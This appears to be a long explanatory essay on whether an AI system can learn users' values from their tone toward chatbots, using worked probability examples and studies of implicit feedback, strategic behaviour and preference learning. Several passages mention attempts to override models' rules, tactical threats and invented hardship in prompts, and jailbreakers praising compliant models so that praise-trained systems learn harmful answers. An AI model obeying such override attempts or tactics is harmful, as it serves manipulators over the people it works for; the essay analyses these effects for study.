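Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 percent of users find it acceptable to threaten people to get what they want. In this example, 5 percent of them would also threaten a chatbot, compared with 0.1 percent of other users. A threat then has a likelihood ratio of 50, ten times that of "please" in the first example.

Out of 100,000 users, 2,000 think it is acceptable to threaten people, and 100 of them threaten the chatbot. Of the other 98,000 users, 98 threaten it. A threat therefore raises the probability that the user thinks threatening people is acceptable from 2 percent to just over 50 percent.

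Suppose that 2 percent of both groups threaten chatbots purely as a tactic, which is 40 users from the small group and 1,960 from the large one. If the remaining users make threats at their original rates, the chatbot is threatened by 138 people who accept threats and 2,056 who don't. The ratio falls to about 3.3, and the probability rises only from 2 to 6 percent.

| Share of both groups who threaten as a tactic | Likelihood ratio of a threat | Probability that the user accepts threatening people |
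|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 25 | 34% |
| 0.5% | 9.1 | 16% |
| 2% | 3.3 | 6% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 4% |

As more users make threats as a tactic, threats lose their value as evidence even faster than a rare "please" does. The ratio halves if just one user in a thousand does this, and if 2 percent do, they write 91 percent of all threats.

As with "please", people who use threats as a tactic may not be equally common in both groups. People who are appalled by threats may refuse to type one even to a machine, so the true ratio is probably higher than 3.3. But even if 10 percent of those who accept threatening people used the tactic, against 2 percent of the others, the probability that a user who typed a threat accepts threatening people would still be only 12 percent, and an assistant that assumed this would be wrong about seven out of eight of these users.

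Even a 51 percent chance that the user wants a threatening letter wouldn't justify sending one. A user who finds a civil draft too soft can ask for a firmer one, but an apology may not repair the damage if the assistant sends the contractor a threat the user never wanted.

### Anger, play and other people's words

Users may be hostile as a tactic or for other reasons. The largest count of hostility comes from Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), who searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023, held mostly on a website where people compare chatbots. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, they estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9 percent of messages, a figure that also includes attempts to make the model ignore its rules and pressure for sexual content.

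The word list often flagged messages that weren't hostile to the assistant. A language model checked samples of the flagged messages and counted only hostility that users expressed in their own voice and aimed at the assistant. The rules excluded quotations, fiction, role-play, code and texts for translation. The model accepted 36 of 73 flagged threats, 21 of 70 insults and 9 of 78 messages with swearing. The list of threats also included "shut up", which is rude but not a threat. An assistant that reacted to words alone would mistake some fiction and translation requests for hostility.

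Much genuine hostility is frustration. TechRadar reports that users often switch between rudeness and kindness within one conversation. It attributes the figure of nearly 70 percent who have sworn at a chatbot to Tidio, a company that sells chatbots. If that figure is roughly right, having sworn at a chatbot is very weak evidence of how a person treats people. Even if every user who approves of abusing people had done it, they would be at most about 1.4 times as likely to have done it as other users, because about 70 percent of those users have too.

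Frustration also tends to build up. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, Zeng and colleagues found that their word list flagged swearing, insults, threats or hateful language in 0.53 percent of second messages and 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. False alarms make both figures too high, but they seem unlikely to explain the increase on their own. Attempts to override the model's rules or order it about aggressively were instead most common in the first message, at 1.14 percent, and fell by half in the second, as one would expect if people arrived with a prepared text.

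Hostile wording followed 3.2 percent of the assistant's apologies and 1.7 percent of its other replies. A difficult task can produce both the apology and the anger, so this doesn't show that apologising provokes people. In a sample of real apologies, more than half only deflected the complaint. These findings suggest that an angry user mostly wants a better answer, as do the messages that *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classifies as frustration with ChatGPT. The complaint "thats still wrong" is about an answer, and the assistant can act on it without forming an opinion of the user.

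Anthropic apparently treats swearing in a similar way. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that leaked source code for the company's coding assistant scans prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, thinks it only tracks user frustration from one release to the next and doesn't change the model's replies, which would make the swearing evidence about the product. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that companies can later use such a signal for other purposes, and judging each user's character would be a particularly bad one.

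Hostility in the first message can't be a reaction to that conversation's answers. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of first messages flagged for harassment or hate differed more than fifteenfold between models, even after they removed repeated prompts. They attribute most of the variation to the users each model attracts. Models with few restrictions attract people who want to see what they can make a model write, and some of the hostile first messages are experiments of this kind.

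Other first messages aren't the user's own words. More than a third of the messages the word list flagged were exact copies of earlier ones. The 6,403 flagged attempts to override a model's rules contained only 2,199 different texts. Someone who pastes such a text chose to use it, but didn't choose its insults or threats and may not have read it closely.

A developer may also have written the prompt. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found many prompts built from identical templates for tasks such as translation. There were so many that they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. If an app's template contains a threat, the developer chose it and the person using the app may never see it, so an assistant would be wrong to treat it as evidence of that person's values.

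A repeated threat, like a repeated "please", adds little evidence of what a user values, because the user may have pasted it into their standard prompt once and gone on sending it for a year. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their habits very little. They measured things like message length and type of task, but they cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which users' choice of words was habitual too.

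### Hardship, true and invented

Jones's theory also covers hard-luck stories. JoVE lists "supplication", which means convincing someone that you are needy and deserve help, among the tactics of ingratiation. Users who invent a crisis in a prompt are using this tactic on a machine.

Some invented hardship is easy to recognise. In the leaked Windsurf prompt, the sick mother is the model's, so nobody could mistake her for the user's. But suppose a user writes, "My mother starts chemotherapy on Monday and I can't get this insurance appeal wrong." An assistant knows that a tip is empty because users can't pay it, but it has no such reason to doubt this story, since people's mothers do get cancer.

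A hardship story can also be both true and tactical, since a user may mention a real illness in the hope that the assistant will try harder. Evidence that such stories are a popular trick should make the assistant less sure of the user's motive and somewhat less sure that the story is true. These are separate questions, and whether the story is true matters more.

Suppose only one such story in ten is true. If the assistant believes all ten, it wastes some sympathy and extra checking on nine people. If it believes none, it treats a frightened person as a manipulator and may overlook that their appeal has to go out before Monday. Believing the stories is better if ignoring a true one is more than nine times as bad as believing a false one, which is surely the case when believing only means adding a kind sentence and answering carefully.

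This reasoning applies only when the help would be harmless even if the story were false. It wouldn't justify giving out someone's home address because the user claims an emergency. People do try such appeals, and some users in Shao and colleagues' study brought up emotional stakes after a refusal.

It also doesn't justify repeating the story elsewhere. If the assistant mentions the illness to the contractor to explain why the deadline matters, it either tells a lie in the user's name or shares private medical information, so it should ask the user first. Even if the story turns out to be false, the assistant can't conclude that the user would tell such stories to a contractor, for the same reasons that apply to the tip.

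### When to take the words at face value

"If he isn't done by Friday, I'll smash his van" is a threat against a real person, so most of the reasons for discounting a threat to a chatbot don't apply. The user could carry it out, and the contractor could get hurt. It is also probably not a prompting trick, since lists of those tricks recommend threatening the model, and it is hard to see how threatening a third party would improve a letter.

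People do exaggerate when they are angry, so the assistant still has to consider whether the user means it. Researchers who label such messages face the same problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a label for replies in which a chatbot endorses a user's violent feelings, and its instructions exclude metaphorical violence that isn't tied to real physical harm. "I'm going to murder him" about a late contractor is usually a figure of speech. A threat that includes a named target, a time and a method is much less likely to be.

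When in doubt, the assistant should lean towards taking such a threat seriously, because helping someone intimidate a tradesman is much worse than the slight awkwardness of asking an exasperated client what they mean. The assistant can also leave the threat out of the letter whether the user meant it or not.

### Responding to abuse without judging the person

An assistant still doesn't have to put up with everything. It can respond to what a user does without deciding what kind of person the user is, just as a barman can refuse to serve a customer who keeps shouting at him without guessing how the customer treats his family.

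Anthropic announced a similar feature in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). The two models can end conversations in its consumer chat apps if a user is persistently harmful or abusive. They may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or if the user asks them to. Anthropic also directs them not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

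The company developed the feature mainly because it is unsure whether its models have welfare that deserves protection, but the feature also avoids the problem of learning users' values rather well. The model has to determine whether the abuse continues after it has tried to redirect the user, which is visible in the conversation. It doesn't have to determine whether the user is cruel, furious, bored or following bad advice. A single pasted threat to punch the model falls far short of the standard.

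The consequences are also limited to the conversation. The user can't send new messages in it, but can edit earlier ones to start a new branch or open a new chat immediately, and Anthropic says the user's other conversations are unaffected. If the same user returns ten minutes later and asks for a letter to a contractor, the assistant can start from the civil draft it would write for anyone else.

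## What goes wrong when a learning system takes tone at face value

A system that learns people's values from their behaviour has to assume something about how values lead to behaviour. If it assumes that people write politely because they value politeness, it will misread everyone who is polite to get a better answer. More messages from the same user won't correct the mistake, and can greatly increase the system's confidence in it. A related problem arises when developers treat thanks and praise as signs of a good answer, though this has sometimes worked well.

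### Working backwards from choices to values

Nobody can observe values directly, so a learning system needs a user model, which is a set of assumptions about how a user's values and beliefs produce what the user does. In one common model, people usually choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a version of this model for robots that learn from demonstrations. In that version, the probability that a person chooses an option *d* is proportional to exp(*r*(*d*)), where *r*(*d*) is how much the person values it. A person who values one option one unit more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

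Suppose a client chooses between a civil and a curt draft of a letter to a contractor. If she values them equally, she picks the civil one half the time. If she values the civil one 1 unit more, she picks it 73 percent of the time, and at 2 units more, 88 percent. The system works backwards from these percentages, so if she picks civil drafts about 88 percent of the time, it infers that she probably values them about 2 units more than curt ones.

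This is reasonable for the drafts, because the client is choosing between ways of treating the contractor. A "please" in a prompt is different, because the user may choose the word for its expected effect on the assistant. Let *c* be the value that a user places on being courteous to the assistant, and *b* the value of the improvement they expect from the word. The probability that they write "please" is then

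exp(*c* + *b*) / (1 + exp(*c* + *b*))

which depends only on the sum. Here are three invented users:

| User | *c* | *b* | Chance of writing "please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes being courteous and expects no benefit | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Doesn't care about courtesy to machines but thinks it helps | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Finds it slightly embarrassing but is convinced that it helps | −1 | 3 | 88% |

A system that leaves out *b* will estimate that all three users value courtesy to the assistant at 2. That is right for the first user, wrong for the second, and has the wrong sign for the third, who would rather not write the word at all. Similarly, someone who dislikes making threats may often type them after hearing that they work, and the system will infer that this person likes making threats.

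To solve this, the system needs information about what the user believes about tone, which it could get by asking. Collecting more messages of the same kind won't help, because every combination of *c* and *b* with the same sum predicts the same messages.

### People who act and people who teach

Milli and Dragan studied a related mistake, in which a robot can't tell whether a person is simply acting or trying to teach it something. In their main example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It has already learned that the pavement is fine, and it sees a person take the pavement.

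A "literal" person goes where she wants. If the grass is allowed, she is equally likely to take either route, so her taking the pavement is only weak evidence that the grass is forbidden. A robot that starts from even odds should then think it 67 percent likely that the grass is forbidden. A "pedagogic" person wants the robot to learn the rule, so she would walk on the grass if it were allowed. If she takes the pavement, the grass must be forbidden. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one will become certain of something it has little evidence for. If it makes the opposite mistake, it learns less than it could have, but its belief still moves toward the truth.

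Robots can also be literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person they assume they are watching. This gives four pairings, and Milli and Dragan prove that they rank as follows whenever the person and the robot share the same goal, with the best first (neighbouring pairs can tie):

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

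The proof relies on each robot responding as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. With a teacher, the pedagogic robot therefore does at least as well as the literal one, which puts the first pairing above the second. With a literal person, the pedagogic robot does no better than the literal one, which puts the third above the fourth. A teacher adjusts her behaviour to help the literal robot, so it learns at least as much from her as from a literal person, which puts the second above the third. The literal robot with a teacher is therefore the safer of the two mismatches.

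Milli and Dragan then tested this on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Tiles of each colour were either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In one condition, participants were rewarded only for their own points. In the other, the researchers told them that a learner would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. These participants more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles. Milli and Dragan gave the routes to literal and pedagogic robots, which had to guess the rules.

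As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach. Although that difference wasn't statistically significant, the theory predicts that the pedagogic robot will do at least as well as the literal one with teachers. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pedagogic robot did better.

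Part of the explanation is that many of the teachers didn't teach the way the pedagogic model assumes. It described only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still the more accurate of the two in the simulation, so the mixture can't fully explain the result. The real participants must also have departed from the model in unanticipated ways, which affected the literal robot less.

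Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour yet worse at inferring its causes. In their example, the better predictor treats two causes of an ambiguous observation as equally likely, while the worse predictor correctly favours the cause that produced it more often. An assistant therefore can't confirm its view of a user's values by checking how well it predicts their next message, because it could correctly predict that the message will begin with "please" and still be wrong about why.

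### Why a tactical user is neither

The result about teachers is reassuring only for users who want the assistant to understand them. Someone who writes "please" to get correct formulas isn't trying to teach the assistant about courtesy, and has probably never considered that it might draw conclusions from the word. She isn't literal in Milli and Dragan's sense either, because she doesn't choose the word for its own sake. Their proof requires that any departure from literal behaviour helps the robot, or at least doesn't harm what the person and the robot achieve together. A tactical "please" may well make the assistant's picture of the user less accurate, so the proof doesn't guarantee that reading it literally is safe.

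Their warning about reading too much into behaviour also applies here, particularly to missing courtesy. A pedagogic assistant would assume that a user who wanted a civil letter to the contractor would have shown it by writing civilly, and would take "Fix column C" as a deliberate sign that the user wants bluntness. About 93 percent of the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied were neither noticeably polite nor noticeably rude, so this assistant would constantly infer preferences that users had not meant to signal.

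A literal assistant makes the opposite mistake with tactical users by assuming they value courtesy when they may not. The harm depends on the task. It is slight if the mistake leads to a civil letter that most clients would have wanted anyway, but it could be substantial if the assistant also concludes that the user would forgive the missed deadline.

### Changing behaviour to suit the system

People adjust their behaviour to what they think a learning system responds to. The best evidence comes from a study of music recommendations, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). Cen, Ilyas and colleagues recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

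Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told a third group neither. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so only the participants' beliefs differed. Those who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought listening time mattered most rated 6.4.

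Some of them may have been taking a hint from the experimenters. But this doesn't easily explain why the listening-time group, whose instructions didn't mention ratings, rated about three fewer songs than people who had received no information. They seem to have assumed beforehand that ratings mattered, and rated less when they heard otherwise. The researchers had also told half of all participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. On average, these people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, although the promise gave no hint about which actions would count.

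In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent of participants clearly described doing such things on their own apps, 28 percent didn't, and the rest gave unclear answers. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 points across sessions. The question also suggested examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up "just to tell Spotify" to play similar ones. The researchers caution that the answers don't necessarily represent the general population.

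The answers show that people can have very different motives for the same click. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. Others withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked because they feared the app would play nothing else. A recommender that took these responses literally would misjudge which songs the participants liked.

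The recommender might still do quite well, because the first participant's click was an honest request for more punk music, which is what the recommender is meant to provide. But someone who types "please" to get accurate formulas isn't asking for courtesy. The music study is therefore good evidence that ordinary people will adapt to a system they know very little about, but it may understate how badly an assistant can misread them. The study also gave participants direct information about the algorithm, whereas chatbot users mostly rely on anecdotes, so their adjustments are likely to be more varied and harder to predict.

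### What happens when an assistant rewards courtesy

Suppose the assistant learns from users' tone and also treats courteous users better, for instance by working longer on their requests or giving them the benefit of the doubt when a request looks suspicious. Users then have an incentive to be courteous, which makes their courtesy worse evidence of what they value.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this kind of situation. People in the model differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can raise the action above its natural level. An observer sees only the action, which reflects both. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural action. The paper applies the model to credit scores, school tests and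 web searches. In Frankel and Kartik's slides for *Improving Information*, gaming ability also includes how much a person stands to gain and how willing they are to cheat.

Their follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), has a simple formula for this:

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

For the assistant, *x* is the courtesy it observes, *η* (eta) is the user's natural courtesy and *γ* (gamma) is the user's readiness to game. *β* (beta) is how strongly the assistant's treatment of users depends on courtesy, and *m* is how easy courtesy is to fake. If everybody had the same *γ*, the assistant could subtract the same amount from everyone's courtesy without losing any information. The trouble comes from differences in *γ* between people. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), a field experiment on how people change their phone use when an algorithm rewards it, estimates that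 people at the 90th percentile find gaming 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. It also found that participants manipulated text messages more than calls, which take more effort. Adding "please" to a prompt takes less effort than either.

To see how much information the assistant loses, suppose that natural courtesy and readiness to game vary equally between users (each with a variance of 1), that the two are unrelated, and that *m* is 1. The assistant treats each user according to its estimate of their natural courtesy, and corrects for the average amount of gaming. The error here is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth:

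| How strongly the estimate follows observed courtesy (*β*) | Share of the variation in observed courtesy that is natural | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

When the assistant ignores courtesy (*β* = 0), nobody has a reason to game it, so courtesy is perfect evidence that goes unused. When the assistant takes courtesy at face value (*β* = 1), its errors are just as large as if it had ignored the data. A developer who noticed this could keep re-estimating the relationship from new data, and would eventually settle at *β* = 0.68. But the error is smallest at *β* = 0.59, where the assistant reacts to courtesy less than the data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik prove that this holds more generally in their model. Reacting a little less reduces gaming, and the improvement in the evidence outweighs the loss from underusing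 it.

Responding less to tone only helps if users know about it. In the model, people see the rule before they act, but chatbot users have to guess it. The controlled tests suggest that courtesy has almost no effect on accuracy, so the true *β* for accuracy is already close to zero, yet some users are still polite because they believe it gets them better answers. A company that stopped its assistant from responding to tone would therefore also have to convince users of this, and they would have little chance of verifying it from their own chats.

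*Muddled Information* adds that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who could already see them. Suppose an assistant shared its record of users' manners with tradesmen who wanted to know which clients were pleasant. Clients who learned of this would start speaking more carefully in every chat, and the assistant would learn less about their natural manners than before.

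### Ten polite messages

An assistant with a long memory will see the same user say "please" many times, and a careless calculation can turn this into near certainty that the user holds the politeness norm. In the single-message calculation, 20 percent of norm-holders and 20 percent of other users always wrote "please" for effect. Among the rest, norm-holders wrote it in 50 percent of their messages and other users in 10 percent. Suppose a user has written it in all ten of their messages.

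A system that doesn't account for tacticians gives each "please" a likelihood ratio of 5. If it also treats the messages as independent evidence, it multiplies the ratios across ten messages and gets nearly 10 million. A system that does account for tacticians uses the discounted ratio of 2.1 for each message, but if it still multiplies them, it gets about 2,000.

Both are badly wrong, because a user who is a tactician in the first message is still one in the tenth. The correct calculation compares how likely a person from each group is to write ten polite messages in a row. For norm-holders, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or 20.08 percent. For the others, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1¹⁰, or almost exactly 20 percent. The ratio is about 1.004, so the ten messages together are practically no evidence.

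| Polite messages in a row | Ratio if the system ignores tacticians | Ratio if it discounts each message separately | Correct ratio | Correct probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 2 | 25 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 45 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | about 2,000 | 1.004 | 50% |

The correct ratio falls as polite messages accumulate. In this example, even users who believe in courtesy leave out "please" half the time unless they are tacticians, so an unbroken run of "please"s is a sign that the user says it for effect.

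This unrealistically assumes that sincere norm-holders decide afresh in each message whether to be polite, as if by tossing a coin. Only about one in a thousand of them would then write ten polite messages in a row. Real people are more consistent. In Talker Research's 2026 poll, 27 percent of the office workers said they used "please" and "thank you" with AI every time, and many of them presumably do so from habit or principle.

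Suppose 40 percent of norm-holders always write "please", half of them on principle, and 20 percent of other users always write it too. After ten polite messages, the likelihood ratio in favor of the user being a norm-holder is 2. If a further 10 percent of the other users always write "please" out of childhood habit, the ratio is 1.3. More polite messages would hardly change either figure. A long record can show that a user always writes "please" but not why, so the ratio then depends only on how common the possible reasons are in each group.

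The ratio is even more sensitive to assumptions when the record has gaps. If the user leaves out "please" in one of the ten messages, the ratio is over a million in the original example, because tacticians there never forget and users without the norm would hardly ever write the word nine times. If tacticians forget once in twenty messages, the ratio drops to 1.1, and nobody knows how often they actually forget. If an assistant has a precise figure for a user's courtesy after a hundred chats, that figure probably comes mostly from the assistant's assumptions.

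### Thanks as a grade for the answer

Developers also use tone as evidence of how good an answer was. A user who writes "great, thanks" probably got a good answer, and a developer can train a model on such signs without asking anyone for a rating. This is called implicit feedback, and it at first seems to avoid the problem because it makes no claim about the user's values.

Taking tone at face value can work very well. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people play a game with a model that can process images. The person described some of ten abstract shapes, and the model had to select exactly those. Afterwards, the model reread the conversations and labelled each of its moves by the person's reply. The researchers gave it "good", "yes" and "correct" as typical signs of approval, along with moving on to the next step, and told it to lean towards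 a negative label if the reply sounded neutral. In the version that worked best, they then trained the model only on the moves with positive labels, and its success rate rose from 31 to 82 percent over six rounds.

The players' replies are unusually honest because a player who says "good" after a wrong move leaves the wrong shape selected and is more likely to lose. Players also gain nothing by flattering the model, and "good" refers to one particular move, which is either right or wrong. Requests to a chatbot seldom meet these conditions.

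Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used ordinary conversations with BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Meta, to train a program to predict which replies would draw a joyful response of at least five words from the user. The five-word minimum excluded a bare "thanks", which people may type without much thought. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible replies each time, and the program picked one. Human judges preferred its picks to the original chatbot's replies 9.5 percentage points more often than the reverse, and the share of controversial replies fell from 17 to 8.5 percent. When the program instead aimed for any response at all, judges saw no improvement, and the share of controversial replies rose to 24.5 percent, perhaps because provocation also keeps people talking.

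The results are less encouraging for modern chatbots and real tasks. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, and labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Positive feedback was rare, while complaints and corrections became common as conversations went on. Many of these were civil. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback because it implies that the first answer fell short, but a system that went by tone would miss it.

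Such feedback is also hard for models to detect. When labeling whole conversations with the researchers' improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none.

In the LMSYS conversations, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read them and found that many were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. When the model complied, the users who wrote these flattered it to encourage it to go further. A system that takes praise as a sign of a good answer would learn to give more harmful ones.

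Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One method makes answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. The others have the model imitate new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written for the purpose, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores for training on LMSYS conversations, where higher is better:

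| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Favour praised answers over criticised ones | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Imitate new answers to random requests | 6.37 | 28.9 | 6.02 | 49.0 |
| Imitate new answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.53 | 28.7 | 5.87 | 49.0 |
| Imitate new answers that take the complaint into account | 6.68 | 24.5 | 5.86 | 41.5 |

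Favouring praised answers did not improve Vicuna on the short questions and made it worse on the hard ones. Mistral improved a little, and it gained much more when the researchers used WildChat conversations, so the method can help. Using what the complaints said helped Vicuna on the short questions, but on WildBench both models did better when the new answers were generated without using the complaints. Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, which needs no feedback from users.

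Even honest thanks come disproportionately from people who thank a lot. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers to polite users and 1,000 to terse ones, and half the answers in each group are good. The polite users say thanks after 50 percent of good answers and, because they were brought up that way, after 30 percent of bad ones. The terse users say thanks after 2 percent of good answers and never after bad ones. Of the 410 thanks the chatbot receives, 400 come from polite users and 150 follow bad answers.

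Thanks are still useful here, since 63 percent of thanked answers are good, compared with half of all answers. But a model trained on thanks learns almost entirely what polite people like, and may apply those preferences to everyone. If polite users also prefer longer and warmer replies, the model will give these to terse users as well. To judge an answer by a "thank you", a system therefore has to account for how readily that user says it.

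### Profiles built from past chats

Some assistants now carry written notes about a user from one conversation to the next. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared two ways to supply them. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot received a profile that a model had written from the person's answers to a long survey, which included psychological questionnaires. A third group's chatbot had no personal information.

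The study is mainly about how such chatbots affect people. It found that how close participants felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personal information. Its design could also be used to check what a system infers from chats. Everyone filled in the survey, including the people whose chatbot relied on earlier conversations, so researchers could have a model predict each person's answers from the conversations and count how often it was right.

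A good score wouldn't be enough to justify inferences from tone. People who spend an hour and a half discussing how to set boundaries or repair a strained relationship reveal a lot about how they treat others, whether or not they say "please" to the chatbot. To measure how much tone contributes, researchers could remove the courtesies, insults and threats directed at the chatbot and test the model again. They would also need conversations about topics like spreadsheets, where the user says little about other people and an assistant might be most likely to rely on tone.

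## Evidence that separates a user's norms from tactics

To learn how a user wants to treat other people, an assistant should look for behaviour that a norm would produce but the wish for a better answer wouldn't. Saying "please" to a chatbot could come from either. Apologising to a plumber for ringing on a Sunday is better evidence, because it doesn't improve the chatbot's answers. Such evidence still has weaknesses, so an assistant writing a letter for the user will often be unsure how the user wants to treat the recipient, and must decide whether to act on its best guess or ask.

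In the earlier example, a fifth of users typed "please" to the chatbot to get better answers, so the word raised the probability that a user held the norm from 50 percent to only 68. Users don't have this reason to be polite when they write to a plumber. If they are otherwise as polite to him as to the chatbot, one polite message to him raises the probability from 50 percent to 83.

### What users write to other people

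*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PROSE, a method that could learn a user's manners from messages they have written. The model attempts a writing task the user has already done, compares the two texts, and revises its description of the user's preferences until its version comes close to the user's. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", checks each against the user's earlier writing, and drops those with little support. PROSE improved the model's writing by 33 percent over an earlier method. However, GPT-4o played the users and followed assigned styles, so the tests don't show how well PROSE would pick up a real person's manners.

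Checking an email against the user's earlier writing keeps the model from reading too much into that one email. But if the earlier writing consists of prompts, the check can't detect a tactic, because a "please" typed for effect in every prompt would look like a well-supported preference. The earlier writing therefore has to be messages to people.

A user's messages to other people can be tactical too, but a client who charms contractors to get her roof finished will want the assistant to charm them as well. She may not be as charming to people who can do nothing for her. To find out, the assistant could look at how she turns down a tradesman she doesn't plan to hire.

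What users write *about* people can be even more useful. If a client who wants a letter to a contractor writes "He's late again, but his father just died", the assistant can infer a good deal about the letter the client wants. But people also vent about someone they would never be rude to, so an angry description of the contractor is weaker evidence than an angry message to him.

Reading somebody's messages is intrusive, and half of any correspondence comes from people who never agreed to it. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. They trained an assistant on simulated interactions with 1,000 invented people, then used simple feedback to adapt it to each real user on the user's own device. The 34 participants in a study reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted. This approach could keep a client's emails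 away from the company, but the assistant would still read what other people wrote. Users could instead choose a few of their own emails as samples. PROSE retrieves at most three earlier samples for each task, so a few may be enough, though people will probably choose the ones they are proud of.

### Edits, objections and direct statements

A client who edits a draft before it goes to a contractor is deciding how to treat that person. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a model infer the preferences behind such edits and apply them to later drafts, with GPT-4 playing the user. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses a similar method for emails to other people. Its instructions tell the model to ignore changes of fact, such as a new date, and to describe changes of style and the circumstances in which the user made them. In one example,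 a user replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first asking someone about available dates. Recording the circumstances is sensible because the client may want a different tone once somebody is late.

However, people often leave AI text unedited even when it changes how they come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals, then gave them AI versions to edit until these reflected their opinions. The writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and mostly slightly. Readers who didn't compare the two versions found the writers friendlier and less angry in the AI text, by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions came across, yet they preferred the AI paragraph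 63 percent of the time. Warning a second group about such distortions didn't reliably increase editing.

People may take more care over a letter to their own contractor, but leaving a draft unedited is still weak evidence that they approve of its tone. Suppose 30 percent of users who dislike a draft's tone change it, and 5 percent of those who are happy with the tone also change it. If a user is equally likely to be in either group, a change raises the probability that they disliked the tone from 50 to 86 percent, while no change lowers it only to 42 percent. An assistant that took every unedited draft as approval would gradually mistake its own tone for the one the user prefers.

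It can also be hard to tell what an edit means. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people adapt AI summaries for children or busy managers, and analysed the work of 30 of them. Only one of the two methods they compared for learning from the edits led to better summaries over time, and all eight people in its group seemed to have just cut sentences, perhaps because they were tired. A client who deletes "I hope the family is well" may likewise find it too warm or just want a shorter letter. Culture may also affect how people edit, since *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on edits, cites work in which revision strategies differed between cultures.

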